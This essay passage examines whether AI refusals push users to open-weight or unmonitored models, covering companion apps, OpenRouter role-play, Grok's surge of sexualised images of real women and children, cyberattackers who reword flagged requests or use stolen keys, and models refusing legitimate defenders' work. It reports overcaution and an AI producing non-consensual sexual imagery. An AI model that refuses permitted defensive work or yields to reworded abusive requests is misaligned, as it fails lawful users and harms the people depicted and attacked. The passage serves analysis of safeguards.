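AI Dungeon is a text game in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, added a filter to block stories that sexualised children. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and players objected that staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. That summer, members of the game's community launched a rival, NovelAI, which ran on open-weight models and promised to encrypt its customers' stories.

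A player who switched had therefore moved to a nearly unmonitored channel. Some players may have switched for the stories that the filter was meant to block, others for sex scenes between adults, and others for more privacy. A count of NovelAI's subscribers would include all of them, so it could not show how much of the material Latitude was trying to stop had moved.

Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, dropped erotic role-play in February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. Many users were attached to their chatbots and complained that the personality they knew had gone. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February. Existing customers had a reason to stay and protest because they could not take a companion's personality and shared history to a competitor. New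 customers could more easily go elsewhere.

In late 2025, after complaints from regulators, safety experts and parents, Character.AI, which offers chatbots for entertainment and companionship, limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the limit in steps to zero by 25 November. The rule covered innocent conversations as well as sexual ones. The company also planned a separate service for younger users, which would give them a permitted substitute, as the expurgated *Decameron* gave its readers. Company records would be a poor guide to the rule's effect, because they would count a teenager who passed as an adult as an adult customer and would not include one who left.

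### Role-play on OpenRouter

Much better figures exist for OpenRouter, which resells access to models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenRouter itself and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, and programming 15 to 20%.

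Open-weight models also gained a larger share of role-play during 2025:

| Models used for role-play | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, from outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, Chinese | 8% | about 15% |

The 15% is what remains after subtracting the other two figures. According to a caption in the paper, however, open-weight role-play is evenly divided between Chinese and other models, so the split is uncertain. The fall in the closed models' share does not depend on that split.

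That fall in closed models' share does not show how many people switched. If total role-play grew by two thirds over the period, closed models would have handled as much of it at the end as at the start, and it may be that nobody left them.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that role-players like open-weight models because content filters restrict them less. They did not test this, and price is another plausible reason. A long chat gets expensive because the model reprocesses the earlier conversation for each reply. Role-play was one of the cheaper kinds of use on the site. One version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost users about $0.39 per million tokens, compared with $1.94 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek model use.

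Across all models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But the paper describes hobbyists as very sensitive to cost, and many role-players are presumably hobbyists. Since OpenRouter offered only one uncensored model in October 2025, most of this role-play probably ran on models that still refused some requests.

Most of the role-play was also not obviously sexual. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. If the adult share was the same among open-weight models alone, adult role-play made up about 8% of all the tokens they processed.

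The true figure could well be higher. The software that sorted the requests used at most the first 1,000 characters of each, or roughly 250 tokens, while the average request on the site had grown to more than 6,000 tokens. The software would have missed a story that began as an adventure and became sexual later.

OpenRouter's customers are also unlike most AI users. They choose a model by name and pay for each token. Many are developers, so one popular role-play app could account for a lot of traffic. Someone who wants cheap role-play has good reason to use the site, while most ChatGPT users have never heard of it. The categories come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agreed to share data for a discount. People writing erotica may have been less willing to agree.

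Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, because a customer can choose another model without opening a new account. Refusals should displace these customers if they displace anyone. But someone who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one on OpenRouter is still using a hosted service. The figures don't include people who run models on their own computers.

### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to providing a test in the other direction, by allowing something it had refused. After it published the first Model Spec in May 2024, many users and developers asked for a "grown-up mode". The company replied that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore where the user's age made this appropriate, while still refusing sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. Users quoted the passage in a thread on its forum, *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*

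In February 2025 OpenAI revised its rules to allow written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). One person in the forum thread reported getting explicit text without any warnings. On OpenRouter, however, role-play and casual chat fell as a share of OpenAI model use during 2025. This is weak evidence that the change attracted few role-players, because programming use grew so fast that role-play could have increased and still lost share.

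The larger change never came. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that verified adults would be able to have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT, and defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. The launch was due in December and then in early 2026. In March the company shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives several reasons:

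- When engineers trained models on datasets that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.
- Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy emotional attachments.
- Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation.
- The system for estimating a user's age was wrong about 10% of the time.

A system that estimates age can mistake children for adults and adults for children. Suppose a service has 900 adult users and 100 child users, and the system is wrong about one in ten of each. It would let in ten children and turn away 90 adults, who might then go to a service with no age check. A stricter setting would let in fewer children but turn away more adults.

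The investors' objection helps explain why smaller companies serve this market. Lin and colleagues cite a report that Muah.AI, a site that uses uncensored models, had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Even if all 14,000 had paid, monthly revenue would have been only about $280,000. That could support a small firm but would hardly matter to OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion. A large company can therefore leave the market for commercial reasons even when the material is lawful, and some of the customers it refuses then go to firms with less reputation to lose.

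In June 2026 the Model Spec still barred the model from producing erotica except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other suitable contexts, according to Karmi (2026), an Arabic report for Mizo News on sexual and violent images made with ChatGPT. The artistic exception allows some sex scenes in fiction, but a novelist cannot be sure which ones the model will write. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported in September that adult mode still had no launch date, and no news of a launch had followed by early December. If OpenAI launches it, researchers could check whether role-play on open-weight models falls in the following weeks. A sharp fall would suggest that many of those users would have preferred to use ChatGPT from the start.

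### Grok and images of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of a mainstream service that allowed what others refused. It has an account on the social network X, which xAI owns. In late 2025, a user could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. From late December, many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses.

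Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase.

The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, each estimated how many of the images were sexual. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) made a separate count. The Guardian reported on a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin who studied what users had asked for.

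| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
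| Trinity College Dublin researcher | About 500 posts | Requests to add or remove clothing on real women or minors without consent | Nearly three quarters |

The results differ mainly because the counts used different definitions. Of the scantily dressed people in the images AI Forensics counted, 81% appeared to be women, which puts such women in about 43% of all the images, close to the Times's figure. The Center used a broader definition that included anyone in swimwear or underwear. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Its 3 million therefore includes some pictures that people made of themselves, as Musk did, and is not a count of abusive images.

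Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether Grok's sexualized images broke local laws. Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the American government took little action at first and that Grok kept operating in the country.

X added its own limits in two stages. On 8 January it restricted image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that users, paying or not, could no longer ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes. It also blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal.

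Some of the activity then shifted to milder images. Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, much as Victorian dealers had turned to goods that were suggestive but not positively indecent. The new limits also did not cover Grok's app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still undressing real people after the 14 January restrictions.

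Researchers could count the images Grok posted on X because they were public, but only xAI can count those made in the app. A fall in public images therefore overstates the fall in use if some users moved to the app. The harm may also have changed. A woman who found a sexualised picture of herself under her own post was publicly humiliated. A picture that stays on the user's computer does not do this, but the user can still send it to her classmates or colleagues, and she may have no idea where it came from.

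Grok was not the only source of non-consensual sexual AI images on X. Marsh's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *Sexualized images on X*, describes a wider problem and quotes a post that invited readers to see a neighbour without clothes. Users whom Grok refused could have found other tools without leaving the site.

### What the surge implies about refusals elsewhere

People who wanted sexual images of a real person had other tools before Grok. They could pay a "nudifying" service, or run an open-weight image model with an add-on trained on photographs of that person. Users uploaded such add-ons to Hugging Face after Civitai banned the add-ons from its site. If refusals by mainstream services had only moved people to these tools, nearly everyone who wanted such images would already have been making them. Grok would then have taken users from the other tools, and the total would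 have stayed about the same.

That is hard to reconcile with the Times's lower estimate, which comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. For the displacement ratio to be close to 1, Grok's users would have had to make roughly that many elsewhere each day if Grok had refused them. It is much more likely that most would have made none. If, to use an invented figure, they had made 300,000 elsewhere over the nine days, refusals would have kept 1.8 million images from being made on Grok and moved 300,000 elsewhere, for a ratio of about 0.17.

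The Times also compared Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because an explicit video takes more work than a still picture of someone in a bikini, and because people made many other images they never posted there. Still, Grok's users needed only to type a reply, whereas the forum drew people willing to look for such material and learn how to make it.

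The surge does not show the effect of refusals alone, however. Other tools cost money or took some skill to use, so ease of use must account for part of the difference. A permissive model that was hard to install would have attracted far fewer people.

Publicity also contributed to the increase. Grok's account was already making images before 31 December, but the large increase followed Musk's posts rather than any known change in its rules. Users copied one another and shared advice on wording requests. Some probably had no wish for such images until they saw others making them. If so, Grok led people to make images they would not otherwise have sought, much as the publicity from censorship can attract new readers. Refusals would have prevented those images too, but without suppressing an existing demand.

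The public setting also attracted some users, because a reply under a woman's photograph let them harass her in front of an audience. A private model has no audience, so those users had less reason to switch to one. The Grok episode is therefore a poor guide to how readers of erotic fiction behave. Their chats are private, they may return to the same story for months, and a cheaper or less restrictive model can give them almost the same thing. A larger share of them will probably switch when a service refuses, though nobody has measured the share in either group.

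### Child sexual abuse material

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample of 20,000 and estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 in 11 days. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would widen it. AI Forensics found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That share is higher than the Center's partly because it includes non-sexual images and 18-year-olds, who are adults.

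According to Engadget, 29% of the 101 images of children in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January. By then X had already restricted the tool that made them. A refusal would have stopped each image before anyone saw it, whereas removing an image after publication doesn't delete the copies people have saved.

A hosted service can also respond to the person who asks. OpenAI announced new measures on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), a user who asks ChatGPT for material that sexualises children now gets a warning and a referral to specialised support, and loses access for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who get around OpenAI's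 safeguards may lose access.

These measures might lead some people to stop and others to look for an uncensored model. OpenAI can count how many people try again after a warning, but not how many switch to another model. Lin and colleagues found that some of the erotic role-play built on uncensored models involved children. If someone ran such a model on a private computer, nobody would warn them, refer them to support or suspend them.

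An image can still be detected later, if the person shares it. OpenAI also released software that scans images for signs of child abuse, including AI-generated images that nobody has reported before, and scores each one to guide human reviewers. It built the software with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and is offering it free to selected companies.

In early tests, the software flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones. At that rate, reviewers who once had to check 100 flagged images to find 20 abusive ones would now have to check 52. A company that scans uploads with the software can catch an abusive image whatever model made it, but it can't catch images that people keep to themselves, upload elsewhere or exchange over encrypted channels.

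## Cybercrime and terrorism: do attackers leave monitored services?

The engineer whose security work Claude Code interrupted assumed that criminals had already switched to models without safeguards, and some have. But an attacker refused by a hosted model has at least four options, and only switching to an open-weight model puts their activity entirely beyond the provider's monitoring.

| Response to a refusal | What the provider can still see |
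|---|---|
| Give up | No further requests |
| Reword the request or use a jailbreak | The requests and the account |
| Use stolen or resold access | The requests, but usually under someone else's name |
| Move to an open-weight model | No further requests |

The cases in the first and last rows look the same in the provider's logs, even if the attacker rents the open-weight model from a hosting company that keeps its own logs.

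### What the threat reports document

AI companies publish threat reports about people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic (2025) described romance scammers, card thieves and other criminals who used Claude, and said such people continually looked for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and shows more clearly what some misusers did after a refusal.

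Many attackers stayed on the service after a refusal and tried again. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian actor who was building surveillance malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the actor disguised the purpose of the work. Claude also refused to help a Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic name real people as militants. The operator asked instead for stories based on anonymous sources, which may have been a milder request or the same accusation in another form.

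An outside investigation found similar behaviour on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in attacks on at least 14 companies. The research group OALABS obtained his working files. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one usage policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He reworded the flagged requests and got help every time, so he had little reason to look for another model.

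Other attackers used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software send requests to a model. One activist who targeted European political parties and their suppliers ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

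A stolen key is valuable even to someone no model has refused, because the owner pays the bill and the provider attributes the activity to the owner. Anthropic's cases therefore show that attackers use stolen access, but not that refusals drove them to it.

One case shows refused requests moving elsewhere. A reseller supplied Claude to virologists in a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and later sent refused prompts to models with more permissive safeguards. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. If the reseller redirected every refused prompt, the displacement ratio for those prompts was 1. Counting users would not have revealed this shift, because the same customers' other prompts still went to Claude.

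Anthropic also found people running models on their own systems alongside Claude. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped his development work on Claude but did not affect the platform. In China, a military researcher connected software for choosing air-defence targets to a model on an internal network. These are doubtful examples of displacement, because an intelligence service or a military institute would have reasons to keep its data on its own machines even if Claude refused nothing.

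At least one criminal group wanted the newest hosted model. After stealing production keys from an AI company, it attacked about thirty others in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased version of Claude, which it never got. The group is unlikely to have made this effort if a free downloadable model had served its purposes equally well, though it may also have hoped to sell the access.

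### Who is missing from the reports

A provider can report only on attackers who use its service, and it catches only some of them. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 attackers, of whom 350 reword their requests, 50 return with stolen access, 400 give up and 200 switch to open-weight models. If the provider later catches 40% of the 400 who reworded their requests or returned with stolen access, it will have 160 cases, none of which involves an open-weight model.

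Of the 600 attackers who left, 200 continued elsewhere, a displacement ratio of about 0.33. If all 600 had continued elsewhere, the ratio would have been 1, but the provider would still have had the same 160 cases. Someone with only a threat report therefore cannot tell which outcome occurred.

The published cases are not a random sample even of the cases that providers catch. Anthropic published its most notable and novel ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts for which the company had enough detail to classify the attacker's methods.

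The researchers rated 33% of these accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. That share would probably have fallen if the more dangerous attackers had been leaving faster than the others. But the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and some dangerous users could have left while even more arrived.

In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya also warns that the most capable attackers may be missing because they deliberately choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. That is plausible, since they have the most to lose from being identified and the skill to run a model themselves.

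Investigators who start from the victim's side can miss an attacker's use of AI. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) explains that in many incidents the technical records show no sign of AI assistance, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can prove. Even when investigators know that an attacker used AI, the victim's records may not show which model.

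### The rise in attacks since September 2026

The best official evidence that attackers are using open-weight models is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post by three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). They reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson writes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the attackers combined software originally written to test an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

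That phrase covers two of the four responses. The difference between them matters because a request sent through an illegal reseller may still reach a mainstream provider, which can detect it and cancel the account. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports how many attackers chose each route, or whether a mainstream model had refused them first.

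The rise seems to have been sudden. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Two months later the officials had observed one. Attacks of this kind are easy to detect, however, so they may make up a larger share of recorded attacks than of all attacks.

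The officials emphasised that the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Attackers might choose an open model for its low cost even if a hosted one would have helped them. As with role-play on OpenRouter, growth in open-weight use is therefore only partial evidence that refusals drive people to open models.

The security company CrowdStrike has observed the same trend. Its analyst Eric Loui said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. He also said that even an easily available model such as DeepSeek could be a powerful attack tool with the right software around it. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the agent found and exploited a weakness after 90 minutes, with very little instruction.

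But four months before the British post, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thought most hackers still preferred mainstream services such as Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required considerable expertise and computing power, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). Both accounts could be true if most attackers still used hosted models in July while a growing minority moved away from them. The accounts also cover different groups, since Walton was discussing hackers generally and the officials were describing attacks with specialised software.

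### WormGPT and services like it

An attacker who cannot run an open-weight model can pay a criminal service that offers one. The best-known of these services is WormGPT, a chatbot that went on sale on hacking forums in 2023. Its seller had reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found two newer services with the same name, one running on Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

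The GitHub clone of WormGPT that 10a Labs found also relied on someone else's model. Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than renting or downloading one, so most of these services are probably existing models with new names and instructions. But some sellers claim to have built their own. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios that underground marketplaces sold both jailbroken mainstream models and "homegrown" ones.

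The choice of model determines who can see the customers' requests. If the service runs on Grok, xAI receives all the requests through the service operator's account. xAI could cut off every customer by closing that account, at least until the operator opened another. If the service runs on a copy of Mixtral, Mistral sees none of the requests. In both cases the operator can read everything, and the police may get those records if they seize the operator's computers.

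Customers of resellers can't be sure which model they are getting. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. A survey would have counted these customers as Claude users, though they had unknowingly moved to another model. The group's software also stole their Claude credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. The risk of theft is a form of friction because it gives criminals a reason to stay with a mainstream service or stop.

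Police operations against other criminal software suggest that when a service closes, it may return or its users may move to a rival. Uren reports that Bumblebee, a program used to install malware, reappeared five months after the police disrupted it in May 2024. Another tool, SystemBC, returned within three months. When the police took down several programs that steal passwords and other data, criminals moved to a rival called Rhadamanthys, which the police took down in November 2025.

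The customers then had to find another product and rebuild their attacks around it. Most of them probably continued, but they lost time. Switching chatbots should be faster than replacing malware, since a customer can send the same request to a new model. The closure of a service like WormGPT may therefore cause a shorter delay than these examples suggest.

### The price of switching

An attacker who moves to an open-weight model usually gets a weaker one. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The gap is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it.

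| | Short tasks | Long attack chain |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network |
| Attempts | Five per task | Ten runs |
| Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag | Four months | Just under seven months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the long chain it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the best model at the time. The institute had found gaps of six to ten months in 2025, so the lag has narrowed.

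AISI is less certain of the long-chain result because it had fewer tests of that kind. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test measures what a model could do against an undefended target. The researchers made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, though a determined attacker might.

A lag in months can be converted into a rough difference in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks about 55% as long (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55), and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about 36% as long.

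These percentages assume steady progress, but in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were among the largest advances AISI had seen. In July the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, before its weights were released. On average it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. An attacker would therefore have lost considerable capability by switching from one of those models to Kimi K3, provided the American company had allowed the attack.

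Usually it would not have. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have additional safeguards. The attackers in its report used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so what they would have lost by switching to an open model depended on how it compared with those. GLM-5.2 did as well on the long chain as Opus 4.5, one of the two models Uren's hacker had used. Someone like him could therefore have switched by mid-2026 with little loss of ability.

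Money is not much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The expertise Walton mentioned may be a bigger obstacle, unless the attacker rents access to an open model.

An attacker who left a monitored service might not need one of the thousands of uncensored models that researchers have counted. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that the ordinary version of GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's short tasks, but not consistently enough to stop the researchers.

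For routine attacks, a slightly older model may be good enough. The British officials found that the recent attacks used only known weaknesses, most of which the victims could have patched. Finding a new flaw in well-defended software is harder, and the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models several months to find and fix such a flaw first. Refusals by the leading models therefore seem more useful against advanced attacks than against routine ones.

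### Terrorism

There is much less evidence about terrorists switching models. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, instead tested how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each request stated a harmful purpose, a benign purpose or no purpose.

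The researchers also compared the answers with what someone could find through ordinary web searches. They counted an answer as useful help only if it went beyond that. The main results were:

- About a third of the responses gave useful help.
- The models refused 57% of the requests outright.
- In another 15% of cases, the model began by refusing or warning the user but then supplied the content.
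- The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of otherwise identical requests that stated a benign one.

Two of the 27 models were altered versions that complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If each model gave about the same number of responses, and every answer from those two counted as useful help, the share for the other 25 models would have been about 28%.

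Each test was a single text question, with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt. Tech Against Terrorism treats its figures as lower bounds because a real user could keep trying. But the average gives a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT, so it does not show how often AI users get such help. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 types of misuse the organisation had identified, and it did not test whether anyone could use the answers to carry out an attack.

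Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, and China's MiniMax was close behind, so the safer models were not all open or all closed. If one model refused someone, they might therefore get help from another ordinary model, perhaps a hosted one. That would be displacement, but a hosted model's provider could still log the conversation and report it.

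Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. The totals do not show how many of the plotters were refused help by an AI tool, or how many switched tools as a result.

The organisation worries that an altered open-weight model would suit terrorists because it is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect. It also accepts that terrorist groups, like other organisations, tend to adopt new technology slowly. An individual who already uses a chatbot every day may keep using it, which would give the provider a chance to notice.

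### Defenders who are refused

People who protect computer systems often ask the same questions as attackers. For example, a defender has to study how malware works to learn what it did to a network. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders. A team at the AI company Scale examined 2,390 interactions from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live systems against professional attackers.

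The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright, or about 290, and gave unusable answers to some others. The rate varied widely by task:

| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a system's security | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

A request was 2.72 times as likely to be refused if it contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit". Telling the model that the work was authorised also made refusal more likely. When the researchers removed such statements from a set of previously refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

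Every refusal in this study was a mistake, because all the users were defenders. The study therefore measures the burden on lawful users but not how many attackers the same rules stopped. The students were also competing under pressure, so their questions may have been more abrupt than a professional security team's.

By comparison, the two models Uren's hacker used flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, or under 1%. He too claimed to be doing authorised work, and a model that has only the text of a request can't check who sent it. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and one counts refused requests while the other counts policy flags across whole sessions. But they suggest that a persistent attacker can meet less resistance than an honest defender who happens to use the wrong words.

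Hugging Face's defenders, who switched to a Chinese open-weight model while fending off an attack in July 2026, remain the clearest example of someone leaving a hosted model because of its safeguards. This may reflect who talks to journalists more than who switches, because criminals, unlike companies, have every reason to keep quiet about why they changed models.

Defenders who switch may also end up with a model several months behind the best, while an attacker who got round the safeguards is still using the stronger one. But a local model lets defenders analyse stolen passwords or customer records without sending them to another company, so some security teams would want one anyway.

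### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to reduce this burden by giving approved defenders more freedom. With this graded access, the provider doesn't have to rely on what a user claims in a request.

Guru and colleagues describe two Anthropic programmes. The Cyber Verification Program lets approved security practitioners continue using the company's models for work that both attackers and defenders do. Automatic safeguards on the most capable models block activities such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies what its most capable model could do in an attack so that it can design safeguards before making the model widely available.

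OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, an article from the chartered accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that these include British banks. OpenAI has also expanded Daybreak, a programme that helps people find and patch weaknesses in open-source software. Many companies build their products on such software, so a single patch can protect organisations that never applied for access.

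Verification takes time. The engineer who complained about Claude Code faced a wait of several business days, while criminals in one of Anthropic's cases went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a defender needs approval before an attack begins. A bank with a security department can arrange that, but a small company may learn that it needs approval only when a model refuses to help during an attack. Switching to an open-weight model would then be quicker than applying.

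Vetted access also gives attackers new credentials to steal. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. A thief with an approved defender's credentials would get a more capable model with fewer refusals, and the activity would at first look like legitimate security work to the provider. The provider would still have the logs, though, and could cancel the access once it noticed the misuse.

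## Where the comparison with print holds and where it fails

Vetted access lets a provider answer some people freely and still keep its logs. People who argue publicly about refusals mostly overlook the logs and consider only whether to answer or refuse. Critics say refusals send people to worse tools, while defenders say refusals stop people who would not go to much trouble to get an answer.

### The case that refusals send people elsewhere

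Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who study free speech at a think tank at Vanderbilt University, warned in 2024 that refusals could push users towards chatbots that specialise in hateful content. They had tried 140 prompts on controversial topics on six major chatbots. None of the prompts asked for hate speech, but the chatbots refused 40% of them. All six refused to write a post opposing the participation of transgender women in women's tournaments, but most would write one in favour. The researchers would prefer a chatbot to answer and add context or opposing facts.

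Their argument is strongest when the substitute is easy to get and does more harm than the service that refused. NPR's report on altered models, carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026), shows how a refused user can hear about one. Someone on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic, a tool for removing a model's refusals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research centre NCITE, told NPR that some altered models respond cheerfully to a plan to build a bomb. He feared that they could encourage someone with no other social contact. If he is right, k, the relative harm of an act that moves, is above 1 for such people.

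Neither the forum exchange nor Hunter's warning shows how many people switch. A later study gives some reason to doubt that refusals on political topics drive much of the demand for uncensored models. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) put 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models and found that refusals had become less common since 2024. All the models except Alibaba's Qwen answered at least 73% of the prompts, and the scores imply an average refusal rate of about 17%. Meta also reported that refusals on debated political and social topics fell from 7% in Llama 3.3 to under 2% in Llama 4.

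Yet producers published uncensored models faster than ever in the following months. If political refusals had been the main cause, production should have slowed. Most users probably wanted these models for other purposes, such as sexual role-play, or found them easier to install than before. Qwen's low score also shows that an open-weight model can be more restrictive than a hosted one.

People who make or sell uncensored models tend to argue from rights rather than displacement. Axios (2024) reported that Erik Voorhees, a founder of Venice, complained of "paternalistic censorship" by the leading AI apps when he launched the service. When Chris (2025) asked him about harmful content in an interview for Bitcourier, he replied that creating content harms nobody. He said that someone might later use it to do harm, but that this no more justified limiting speech with a machine than speech with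 a pencil. In the NPR report on WNYC's website, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, similarly says that criminal use follows from models being tools.

The pencil comparison works for an essay or a story about fictional adults. It works less well for a phishing program, because a pencil does not supply the skill to write one. It fails for sexual images of children, because making them is itself a crime.

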